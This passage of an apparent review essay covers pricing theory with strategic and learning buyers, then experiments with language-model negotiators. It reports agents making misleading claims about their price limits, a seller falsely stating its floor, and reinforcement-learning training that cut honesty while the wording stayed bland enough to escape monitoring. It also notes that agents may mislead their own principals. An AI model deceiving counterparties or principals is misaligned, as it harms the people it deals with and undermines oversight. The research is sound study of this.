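The gap grows with the number of sales to come, because a seller with a million ahead wants to know the limit to about a millionth. If the buyer's limit is barely above 0.5, halving would get one acceptance and then nineteen refusals, for a loss of about 9.5. The cautious search would meet five refusals and lose about 2.5. Over T sales, the loss from halving can grow in proportion to log T, and the loss from the cautious search in proportion to log log T. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no method can improve on the cautious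 search's rate by more than a constant factor. Either loss is trivial next to the 500,000 that this buyer will pay over a million sales, so a patient seller loses almost nothing by not knowing the limit of a buyer who answers honestly.

The products can also differ from one sale to the next. Paes Leme and Schneider consider a buyer who puts a hidden value on each of several features, so her limit for a product depends on its features. Each answer she gives rules out some combinations of values. For a fixed number of features, their algorithm's regret still grows only as log log T. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) adapts the search to markets that must attract both buyers and sellers, and reaches the same rate.

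Learning is much slower when every sale is to a different person. Kleinberg and Leighton also studied buyers whose limits are random draws from a distribution that the seller doesn't know. The seller can learn how many people would pay each price but not the next buyer's limit, so the fair comparison is with the best single price. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) recounts that no algorithm can keep the regret below the order of √T, which is 1,000 for a million buyers.

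### Refusing early to look poor

All of this assumes that the buyer accepts every price below her limit, but she has a reason not to. If a buyer whose limit is 0.70 acts as though it were 0.20, the halving seller asks 0.5 and 0.25, which she refuses, and then 0.125 and 0.1875, which she accepts. She gives up two worthwhile purchases, but by the third offer she has gained 0.575 in total, compared with 0.275 for an honest buyer. If the seller settles at 0.1875, she gains about 0.51 on every later purchase, while the honest buyer gains about 0.01.

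Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem because it arises in online advertising. Ad exchanges auction the space on a web page as the page loads. In a fair number of these auctions only one advertiser bids, so the seller's minimum price is effectively a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may buy thousands of such spaces a day. Ordinary learning algorithms do badly here because they are designed to match the best fixed price given the buyer's past responses. If the buyer has refused everything above 0.20, that price is 0.20, and an algorithm that learns faster settles on it sooner.

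Amin and colleagues therefore defined strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer then chooses the answers that serve her best over the whole series. How much the seller can learn depends on how patient she is. Amin and colleagues measure this by adding up her discount factors, and they call the sum her horizon. If each purchase is worth 1 per cent less to her than the one before, her horizon is about 100, even in a very long series. They proved that for any algorithm there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the horizon. For a horizon of 100, that minimum is about 8, which is negligible over a million sales. A buyer who doesn't discount at all has a horizon of a million over the same series, so the loss can be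 more than 83,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of sales.

A simple rule works against an impatient buyer. The seller starts at 1, lowers the price slightly after each refusal, and never raises it. An acceptance can't be used against her later, so her only reason to hold out is the next small cut. For a million sales, Amin and colleagues' formula gives a cut of about 0.1 per cent. If the buyer's limit is 0.70 and her horizon is 100, their analysis implies that she will accept by the time the price falls to about 0.64, and that the seller will earn roughly nine tenths as much as with full knowledge. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) improved on this by returning to the cautious search and repeating every refused price several times, so that the buyer loses several purchases with each false refusal. Against impatient buyers, this method's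 regret grows roughly as log T times log log T, while the falling-price rule guarantees only regret of order √T.

Amin and colleagues found it surprising that a seller can easily learn what a buyer would pay but has trouble using that knowledge. If the seller posts random prices that don't depend on the buyer's answers, she has no reason to lie, and the seller will soon have a good estimate. Once prices start to depend on that estimate, a patient buyer will change her answers.

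Economists had met the same difficulty in long-term contracts, where they call it the ratchet effect. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1988) study a seller and a buyer when only the buyer knows how much a service is worth to them. Trade gradually reveals that value, and the parties may be unable to promise in advance not to exploit what it reveals. Suppose a monthly service costs nothing to supply, seven customers in ten would pay 1,000 dollars a month, and the rest would pay 600. If the service lasted only one month, the seller would charge 1,000 and earn an average of 700 per customer.

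When the seller sets a new price each month for a year, a customer who pays more than 600 in January reveals that she is one of the seven, and will pay 1,000 a month from February on. If she refuses and the seller takes her for one of the other three, she saves 400 a month for eleven months, or 4,400 dollars. No January price can make up for that, since even a free month is worth only 1,000 to her. At 600 or less everyone accepts, so the seller learns nothing. It may have to charge everyone 600 until near the end of the year. It would earn more if it could commit to charging 1,000 every month, whatever it learned, but a customer has no more reason to believe that commitment than to believe a store that says its assistant can't read her messages.

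Laffont and Tirole (1988) found the same effect where a principal revises an agent's incentive scheme after seeing its first-period results. They proved that no first-period scheme gets agents of every ability to reveal their ability, and that when the principal is only slightly unsure of the agent's ability, many different types of agent behave alike under the best scheme. So repeated dealing doesn't always inform the uninformed party, but it does when the people on the other side answer honestly, can't wait, or don't realise that their answers set their future prices.

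### Selling to a learning algorithm

A buyer may hand the bidding to software that learns too, and the seller can then exploit the way it learns. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study how much a seller can earn from a buyer who uses a no-regret algorithm. Over many rounds, such an algorithm does on average at least as well as it would have done by sticking to the single bid that turned out best. This looks like a good guarantee. They cite a study of advertisers on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which found that most of them bid in ways consistent with no-regret learning.

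Many standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based. They total what each bid has earned, or would have earned, in all rounds so far, and almost never choose a bid whose total is clearly behind another's. Formally, if bid i trails bid j by more than γT after some number of the T rounds, the algorithm picks i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Common versions of the widely used algorithms EXP3, Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader have this property. Because the totals cover all past rounds, a run of good rounds can outweigh a long run of bad ones.

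Braverman and colleagues' example is easier to follow with 1,200 rounds. In each round the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer with probability one half, and 50 cents or 1 dollar with probability one quarter each. The buyer's algorithm receives the value before it bids and keeps a separate set of totals for each value. A seller that knows these odds and charges the best fixed price earns an average of 25 cents a round, or 300 dollars in total. Suppose the seller instead offers only two options: a bid of zero, which wins nothing, and a high bid, which always wins at a price the seller sets as follows.

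| Rounds | Price | When the buyer bids high | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 | free | at every value | $0 |
| 601 to 800 | $1 | at every value | $200 |
| 801 to 1,200 | $1 | when the item is worth 50 cents or $1 | $200 |

For the first 600 rounds, the high bid wins a free item, so its running total of gains rises at every value. Then the price jumps to 1 dollar. When the item is worth 25 cents, each purchase loses 75 cents, three times what each free one gained, so the total takes 200 rounds to fall back to zero. Until then, the high bid looks better than staying out, and the algorithm keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 50 cents, each purchase loses exactly what a free one gained, so the total doesn't reach zero until the final round. The seller earns 400 dollars, a third more than the best fixed price would bring in.

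Braverman and colleagues proved that, with more options and better timing, the seller can collect almost the full value of the items from a buyer using any mean-based algorithm, nearly 600 dollars in this example, and leave the buyer with almost nothing. The seller doesn't need to know the buyer's values, because the same scheme works for all of them. But it does need to know how the buyer's software learns, and the buyer must not know how the prices will change.

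Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer could go on paying 1 dollar for something worth 25 cents, because a buyer partway through the series can't tell whether the high prices are an anomaly or the new normal. The mistake is obvious only to someone who has seen the whole price schedule. How much the buyer loses compared with a fixed price depends on that price. In the simple version of the scheme, the buyer ends up 150 dollars ahead, all of it from rounds when the item was worth 1 dollar. Fixed prices of 25 cents, 50 cents and 1 dollar would each earn the seller 300 dollars, and would leave the buyer with 300 dollars, 150 dollars and nothing, respectively. Except in extreme cases, such as the one where the seller takes everything, Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could sometimes gain from being exploitable in this way.

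Some learning algorithms resist this kind of exploitation. In the example, when the item was worth 50 cents, the software would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 25 cents, which was to stop buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues modify standard algorithms so that, at each value, the software also compares its results with those of its policy at every lower value. A buyer with no regret towards those policies would not have done meaningfully better by acting as though the item were worth less to it, which is the condition an honest auction has to meet. Against such a buyer, no seller can earn more than the best fixed price would bring, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

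A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, but this helps only partly. Suppose the software may bid 25 or 50 cents and pays whatever it bids, and the seller accepts only 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and either bid after that. When the item is worth 1 dollar, bidding 50 cents gains 50 cents in each of the 1,200 rounds, while bidding 25 cents gains 75 cents in only 800 of them. The total from bidding 25 cents catches up only at the very end, so the software keeps bidding 50 cents through the last 800 rounds, when the seller would accept 25. The seller earns 350 dollars in all, halfway between the 300 it would earn honestly and the 400 it got by luring the software into overbidding.

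Later work looks for algorithms with stronger protection. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) considers an auctioneer who sells to several learning bidders and can change the auction format from round to round. It judges a bidding algorithm by how much revenue the auctioneer can extract from it, whatever the bidders' values. An ordinary no-regret guarantee would not reveal whether an algorithm can be exploited this way, because it compares the bidder only with a single fixed bid facing the same prices. A firm choosing bidding software would need to ask about both the no-regret guarantee and the revenue an auctioneer could extract.

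### Knowledge drawn from other people's data

A buyer who reveals nothing about herself can still become predictable if similar people share their data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model platforms that buy personal data from users and use everyone's data to estimate each person's type, meaning whatever private characteristic the platform wants to know. At least some of the users value their privacy. When one user shares her data, she also reveals something about the others, who had no say in it. Economists call this side effect an externality.

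When people's data overlaps, a platform can buy it for much less than their privacy is worth to them. For example, Ana and Ben are so alike that either one's data reveals 80 per cent of what there is to know about the other. Full information about either of them is worth 100 dollars to the platform, but each values their privacy at 120. If their data had nothing in common, the platform would have to pay each of them more than the information was worth, so it wouldn't buy. But if Ben expects Ana to sell, he expects to lose 96 dollars' worth of privacy whether or not he sells, so he will sell the rest for 24. Ana will do the same if she expects Ben to sell. The platform then pays 48 dollars in total for information worth 200 to it, and Ana and Ben lose privacy they valued at 240. Together they are 192 dollars worse off, even though each made a sensible choice given what the other was doing.

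In this example sharing also destroys value overall, because the platform gains 200 dollars while the users lose privacy worth 240, so closing the data market would help. If Ana and Ben valued their privacy at only 80 dollars each, the total loss would be 160 and sharing would create value, but they would still lose because each would be paid only 16. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the general conditions under which shutting down data markets raises welfare. They also find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and excessive sharing, and may make them worse. Users do better when their data overlaps less, since each then has more left to protect and can ask more for it. Having a mediator handle the sharing also improves efficiency.

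A platform can even use other people's data to learn something about a user that she doesn't know herself. Every model so far has assumed that the buyer knows what the product is worth to her. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time, and she slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are glossy, meaning that they have features that make them seem better than they are. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an account of the same research, explains that a platform can learn which products are glossy from the experiences of similar users, so it can predict which ones she will overrate.

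Whether a customer gains or loses from the platform's knowledge depends on how long a subscription can seem better than it is. Suppose a platform can sign her up for one of two subscriptions for a year, and each month charges her what the subscription seems to be worth. The sound one is worth 10 dollars a month and seems to be. The glossy one is worth 4 but seems to be worth 12 until she learns its true value, after which she pays 4. The sound one brings in 120 dollars over the year. If she takes three months to learn the glossy one's value, it brings in 72, so a platform that can tell them apart offers her the sound one. A platform that couldn't tell them apart would offer her the glossy one half the time, so the platform's knowledge saves her from overpaying by an average of 12 dollars.

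If the gloss lasts ten months, the glossy subscription brings in 128 dollars. The informed platform now always chooses it, and she loses 80 dollars, twice the average loss with a platform that chose blindly. In the full model, the platform can also change its offers as the user learns, but Acemoglu and colleagues still find that better information helps users when glossiness is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived. They also find that a wider range of products can leave users worse off, since the platform has more low-quality glossy ones to offer.

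Finding out sooner, for instance from someone who bought the product last year, would protect this user. Refusing early would not, because she doesn't know that she has anything to hide. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the researchers, says in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that AI-powered platforms know more about consumers' preferences than the consumers do. This is an assumption in the model, and measurements are needed to show whether systems can predict people this well.

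### Memory, patience and identity

The price search needs a seller that remembers each answer and a buyer whose limit stays the same. If her limit changes between purchases, the seller can infer little about the next one from an old answer. Memory can also be one-sided, since a shopper's language-model agent may start every conversation with only its instructions while the store keeps a log of every conversation. Such an agent can't carry out a plan of refusing now to pay less later unless its principal writes the plan into the instructions. It also wouldn't be lured by the free items the way a mean-based algorithm is, because it keeps no running totals, unless it could look up its past results.

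Patience protects buyers only if they buy often. Amin and colleagues assumed that advertisers are less patient than the sellers of ad space because an advertisement loses its value quickly, for example once the film it promotes has opened. Most shoppers are in an even weaker position. Someone who buys a laptop every five years gains almost nothing by seeming poor today, whereas a supplier that negotiates with the same retailer every week might gain a lot. The models therefore suggest that large repeat customers are better able than individuals to defend themselves against a seller that learns.

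To plan around the seller's algorithm, the buyer also has to know what it is. Amin and colleagues assume she can read it before she starts. Braverman and colleagues think this is unrealistic for search advertising, because search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky that found strategic bidding in search auctions, while the Bing study is consistent with bidders who simply learn from results. Advertisers probably differ, and a seller that can tell which kind it faces has another piece of private information.

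Identity matters because a buyer gains from lying only if she herself gets lower prices later. Amin and colleagues point out that when each buyer comes only once, none has a reason to refuse a good price, since the lower prices would go to strangers. The seller then gets honest answers and can use them to set prices for later buyers. If a buyer can return under a new name, her record doesn't follow her. In the monthly service example, she could accept any price within her limit in January and return in February as a new customer. But a new account does little to protect her if the seller can estimate her limit again from her phone, her postcode and the purchases of people like her.

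## Experiments: language-model negotiators with unequal information

In theory, a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay and can make one final offer takes almost the whole surplus. Language-model agents usually haggle over several rounds instead. In that setting, the better-informed agent came out ahead in one small experiment but clearly behind in a larger one.

### A supplier that knows the purchaser's budget

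Huang and colleagues had a supplier's agent and a purchaser's agent bargain over a price for up to ten rounds, with the supplier always speaking first. The supplier knew its cost, c, and the purchaser knew its budget, m, the most it would pay. The cost and budget were 40 and 120 dollars in one version and 70 and 150 dollars in the other, so the surplus, m − c, was 80 dollars in both.

The researchers then varied what else the supplier knew across four levels. At the first level, it knew only its own cost. At the second, it had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. At the third, it knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and at the fourth, it also knew the purchaser's exact budget.

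The index (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the agreed price, c the supplier's cost and m the purchaser's budget, measures the supplier's share of the surplus. It is 0 if the supplier sells at cost and 1 if it gets the whole budget. The index was highest when the supplier knew the budget, reaching 0.56 in the first version and 0.68 in the second, or prices of about 85 and 124 dollars. In the first version, a supplier that knew the purchaser would pay 120 dollars still left it about 35 of the 80 dollars at stake, much more than a seller making a final offer would leave.

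Both sides did worst at the third level of the second version, where the agents hardly ever reached a deal. A plausible reason is that the supplier knew its position was strong but not how far it could push, while the purchaser's best defence was to bluff about having alternatives. A supplier that also knew the purchaser's budget would have known where to stop. If the pattern is real, partial knowledge did more damage than full knowledge, because a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing.

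This result may not be real, though. Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so a single negotiation moves the agreement rate by 33 percentage points. According to a caption in their results, the data also do not establish which groups of runs belong to which conditions, so their chart of failed deals cannot confirm which conditions had the failures. The supplier's share did not rise steadily with its knowledge. The vague hint slightly lowered that share in the first version and raised it in the second.

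It is also hard to tell how much the supplier gained from the knowledge itself. According to the paper's appendix, the purchaser's own position gets worse from level to level, first because it has a deadline and then because it has no other supplier. A purchaser in that position might pay more even if the supplier knew nothing about it. Only the step from the third level to the fourth isolates the effect of knowing the budget, and the second version had hardly any third-level deals to compare.

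### When the uninformed side did better

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran a larger and cleaner test. Each of five models played both buyer and seller in 320 negotiations over cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, they set the seller's minimum price at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept.

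The agents bargained by Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. They had up to six rounds and sent each other a message with each price. Depending on the condition, both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from.

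The table gives the seller's advantage, the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero is an even split, and a negative figure means the buyer got more. The last two columns give the informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Model | Advantage: both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Honesty: informed seller | Informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
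| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

With every model, the agent that knew less got more of the surplus. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58 to 70 per cent. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62 to 68 per cent.

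Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the pull of an opening figure on the final price. The uninformed agent opened with an extreme price, and the informed one made concessions towards it. To see how ignorance could make an opening more extreme, take a rice seller with a limit of 1.65 and a buyer with a limit of 2.55, each in the middle of its range. Suppose each opens with the best price it thinks the other might accept, and both then concede at the same rate.

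An informed seller opens at 2.55, because it knows the buyer won't pay more. The uninformed buyer opens at 1.20, because the seller's limit could be that low. They meet at about 1.88, and the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus. If neither is informed, they open at 3.00 and 1.20, and if both are, they open at 2.55 and 1.65. In both cases they meet at 2.10 and split the surplus evenly. This crude rule predicts the direction of the results correctly but somewhat overstates their size.

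It also suggests that the informed agents were making a mistake. An agent should not end up worse off for having information that it can ignore and that its counterparty doesn't know it has. The uninformed agent's instructions did not mention that the other side knew its limit, so an informed seller could have acted as though it knew nothing and opened at 3.00. When neither side was informed, the split was close to even for three of the five models and favoured the seller for the other two.

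The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2, also one of the five negotiators, read the messages alongside both true limits and rated each informed agent's honesty. A score of 0 meant outright lies about the agent's own limit, 1 meant misleading claims that were not technically false, and 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading anyone. Every average in the table is close to 1. These are one model's ratings of wording, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues say terms such as "lying" should be taken as metaphors.

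In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as 1.32 dollars. It told the buyer it couldn't go below 2.30, and they traded at that price. The buyer would have paid up to 2.64, so the seller took about three quarters of the surplus. A false claim can evidently increase an agent's share in a single deal, but misleading claims did not win the informed agents a larger share on average. One passage in the paper attributes the price gaps to concessions by trusting, uninformed agents, but the paper's own figures show the reverse.

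### A buyer with a secret about demand

The largest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The private knowledge here is instead about demand. A buyer who resells a product at 60 dollars knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40. The seller, whose cost is 30 dollars a unit, thinks the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

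The study compares the agents with an equilibrium in which each side revises its beliefs after each offer. Parties playing that way would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. They still agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, before subtracting any cost of delay.

Each agent's instructions include both sides' discount factors, which set how much of a gain's value survives each round of delay. A side with a factor of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent and a side with 0.4 keeps 40 per cent, so the more patient side loses less by holding out. In equilibrium, a buyer at 0.4 facing a seller at 0.9 would get about 13 per cent of the surplus, and with the factors reversed it would get 91 per cent. The buyer agents got 40 and 71 per cent, so patience shifted the split in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted.

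The study used four factors (patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand, and who proposed first) to explain variation in the buyer's share, and together they explained only about 15 per cent of it. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation, or about 14 per cent of the total. The four factors did not include the company that made the model, although the buyer's average share ranged from 40 per cent with OpenAI's models to 70 per cent with Alibaba's when each model played itself.

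A firm that deploys an agent writes this number into the prompt, and it can differ from the firm's true cost of waiting. Ten rounds between two agents may take only minutes, so even a firm in a hurry can tell its agent to bargain patiently. In these experiments, however, the other agent could see the number, which a real counterparty usually could not.

The buyer always knew the demand and the seller never did, so the study cannot show how much the knowledge was worth by comparing buyers with and without it. It does show whether the agents used the knowledge sensibly. A buyer that expects to sell 80 units might pretend to expect 40 so that the seller accepts a smaller payment. But the buyer then has to order about 40 units, which cuts the surplus from about 2,160 dollars to 1,200.

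An impatient high-demand buyer has the most reason to pretend that its demand is low, because it would usually get a smaller share of the surplus. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, a high-demand buyer earns about 1,080 dollars by being honest and only 720 by taking the low-demand contract. If it is impatient and would get just 13 per cent, it earns about 281 dollars by being honest and 364 by pretending.

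The agents did not follow this incentive. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones least often when they were impatient, which is when it would have helped most. They do seem to have understood the tactic. Based on their reasoning, the study classified them as posing in an average of about 14 per cent of their turns. It gave the same label to about 1 per cent of turns by buyers that really had low demand.

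### Why the results differ

On the scale in the table, the supplier's best results in Huang and colleagues' experiment were advantages of +0.12 and +0.36, while informed sellers in the grocery experiment had advantages of −0.17 to −0.41. Chance could explain part of this gap, since the first experiment had only three runs per condition, but differences between the designs could also contribute.

The supplier in the first experiment always spoke first, but that probably doesn't fully explain its success. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the informed buyer got 54.1 per cent of the surplus when it made the first proposal and 52.8 per cent when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because that buyer's knowledge was about its own demand, and an agent that knows the other side's budget has more to gain from making the first offer.

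The rule of trading halfway between the two prices probably doesn't explain the result either, because it treats buyers and sellers alike and so has no built-in tendency to reward ignorance. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried alternating offers in some preliminary runs and got qualitatively similar results.

The ranges probably matter more. An uninformed buyer of rice knows that the seller's limit is between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars, so it has a low figure to open with and can be sure that any seller would accept 2.10. Both sides naming 2.10 every time would be an equilibrium in all four conditions, so neither side needs private knowledge to reach a deal, and the agents closed at least 97.5 per cent of deals. The losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable arise only when the two ranges overlap. Huang and colleagues describe a purchaser that knows its own budget but nothing about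 the range of the supplier's cost, so it has less information to bargain with. Neither study varied knowledge of the range while holding other features fixed, so its importance remains a guess.

The experiments also differed in the kind of knowledge they gave the informed agent. A supplier that learns the purchaser is desperate has a reason to hold firm, whereas a seller that knows only a number still has to decide how to use it. Anchoring could also favour either side. In Huang and colleagues' account, the supplier used its knowledge to open high and concede little, while in the grocery negotiations the uninformed agent made the more extreme opening offer.

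Theory also does not settle which side should have won the grocery negotiations. The prediction that the informed side takes most of the surplus comes from models with final offers or costly delay. When both sides name prices simultaneously, the best reply to any acceptable price is to name the same one. If both limits are known, any price between them can be an equilibrium, and the even splits between fully informed agents are one of many possible outcomes.

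Human bargainers are also drawn to even splits, but what they count as even depends on what they know. In 1979 the economist Alvin Roth and his colleague Michael Malouf reported an experiment in which pairs of people divided lottery tickets, and each person could win only their own prize. In some games one prize was worth three times the other. People who knew only their own prize split the tickets about equally. When both knew both prizes, they tended to give more tickets to the person with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together.

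Roth and J. Keith Murnighan followed this up in 1982 by varying which player knew both prizes. The shift depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both, since that player could then argue for more tickets. Private knowledge helped people who could use it to make a claim about fairness. A grocery seller that knows both limits can't make such a claim, because revealing its own low limit would only invite a lower offer.

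### Training a negotiator for profit

Off-the-shelf chat models have had much more training in being agreeable than in haggling. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the effect of training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to haggle. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's score was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The score included no separate reward for deception.

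They trained the model as a buyer that knew both sides' price limits, against an untrained seller that didn't, and separately as an informed seller against an untrained buyer. They compared two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. On a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's, the trained buyer lowered the average price by about 0.45. The trained seller raised it by 0.35 with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO. The trained buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35, and the trained seller's fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the algorithm.

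With CISPO, the average price in completed deals was 1.025, slightly more than the good was worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyers would have done better, on average, to refuse every deal.

Under the trading rule, the final price never exceeds the buyer's bid, so a final price above the buyer's limit means the buyer bid more than its limit. The seller's pressure therefore worked only because the buyer's agent did not keep to the limit it had been given. A line of ordinary code blocking such bids would have prevented the loss, but the seller could still have taken nearly all of the surplus.

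The aggressive CISPO seller was less successful than the GRPO seller. Its rate of completed deals fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. After allowing for lost deals, the CISPO seller's average gain rose by 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller.

It is less clear what the agents learned from training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested the trained agents with both sides given the same facts, which separates skill from information. The CISPO seller raised the price by 0.48 when both sides knew both limits, as much as when it alone was informed, so it had apparently learned to bargain harder rather than to exploit what the buyer didn't know. The trained buyer's advantage did depend partly on information, since it lowered the price by about 0.3 when both sides were fully informed and by about 0.45 when only the buyer was.

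A single model also learned by playing both roles against itself. In most conditions, the price moved in the seller's favour and the agents closed fewer deals. When only the buyer was informed, the CISPO version realised 83 per cent of the possible surplus, down from 90 per cent before training.

In a negotiation over salt, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties. It asked for $7.00, though the salt was worth $6.17 to the buyer and the seller could have accepted $4.52. They traded at $6.50. The messages before training were almost as bland, so anyone monitoring only the wording would have missed most of the change.

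These results come from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, mostly negotiating against an untrained copy of itself. A stronger buyer would probably not pay more than its limit. But the training shows that the informed side's poor results in the grocery negotiations are not a fixed property of language-model agents.

### Stronger models and people who did not notice

In a market at Anthropic in December 2025, AI agents bargained over real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of nineteen ping-pong balls, rather than the invented goods of the earlier experiments. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the 69 participants, all employees, each had a budget of 100 dollars and gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes. The agents then bargained without consulting them again.

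Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one, which produced 186 deals, led to real exchanges. In that version and one other, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents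 chose whom to trade with, so a model that was better at finding keen buyers would also appear to be better at haggling.

Instructions to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or what a buyer paid. They also had no statistically significant effect on what a seller got, once the analysis accounted for higher asking prices. But the grocery agents changed a great deal when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained them for profit. Training a model to be tough may affect its behavior much more than telling it to be tough.

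Anthropic then asked the participants to rate the deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had bought and sold, and 11 preferred Haiku's results.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The survey only partly supports this. Chance might easily produce a 17 to 11 split, but so might people noticing a modest difference some of the time, and 28 people are too few to tell which happened. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher for Opus, but this difference was not statistically significant either. However, participants had the unusual advantage of being able to compare all four sets of results. Someone using a single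 agent in a real market would see only one price, with no others to compare.

The outcomes differed here mainly because of the agents' skill, since Opus and Haiku agents received the same kind of instructions from the people they represented. But Anthropic, as the operator, also had private information, because it knew which participants had the weaker agent and they did not. An operator that sold both grades of agent would likewise know which of its customers had the weaker one.

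The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also found that the stronger model got the larger share when both models were OpenAI's, but not always when they came from different companies. A GPT-5.2 seller left a GPT-5 mini buyer with 35 per cent of the surplus, and a GPT-5.2 buyer took 52 per cent from a GPT-5 mini seller. Alibaba's leading model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the leading models of OpenAI and Google.

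### Agents on the uninformed side

An agent that lacks information can protect itself by doubting what it hears, getting the other side to reveal what it knows, or at least refusing any deal that would lose money. The experiments give some evidence on all three.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the agents' credulity as well as their honesty, on a scale where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. Uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 when only the other side was informed. When each side knew only its own limit, scores ranged from 1.44 to 2.05. Agents were thus more trusting when the other side knew more. This may be because the instructions mentioned the other agent's uncertainty in the second case but not its full knowledge in the first.

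Trust did the untrained agents little harm, because they still won the larger share. It may be more harmful against a trained opponent. The buyer's credulity rose by 0.46 when it faced the informed seller trained with GRPO, although the buyer had not changed.

Drawing out information takes more skill. A seller that doesn't know the demand can offer terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learn from the answer. In the equilibrium that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses, a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's first offer and a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order. When the sellers' agents went first, they instead proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two likely levels of demand. An order of 60 would lose about 366 dollars of the surplus with either buyer. Later rounds usually corrected the quantity but delayed the agreement.

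Buyers knew more about demand than sellers but were worse at refusing losses. They accepted loss-making contracts in 5.1 per cent of negotiations, compared with 1.4 per cent for sellers, although the instructions told both to reject them. The seller only had to check that the payment covered its cost, while the buyer had to work out what the demand was worth, and in most of the loss-making deals it overestimated the revenue. GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason step by step, was involved in the most such deals, with one side or the other losing money in 36 per cent of its negotiations. The three leading models made no loss-making deals when they negotiated against themselves.

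## Experiments: agents that know what their own side does not

The grocery sellers misled a stranger, but an agent can also mislead its own principal, who delegated the work partly to avoid having to keep track of it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem and measure part of its cost by the agent's rent, which is whatever the agent gets beyond the minimum it would have accepted to do the job.

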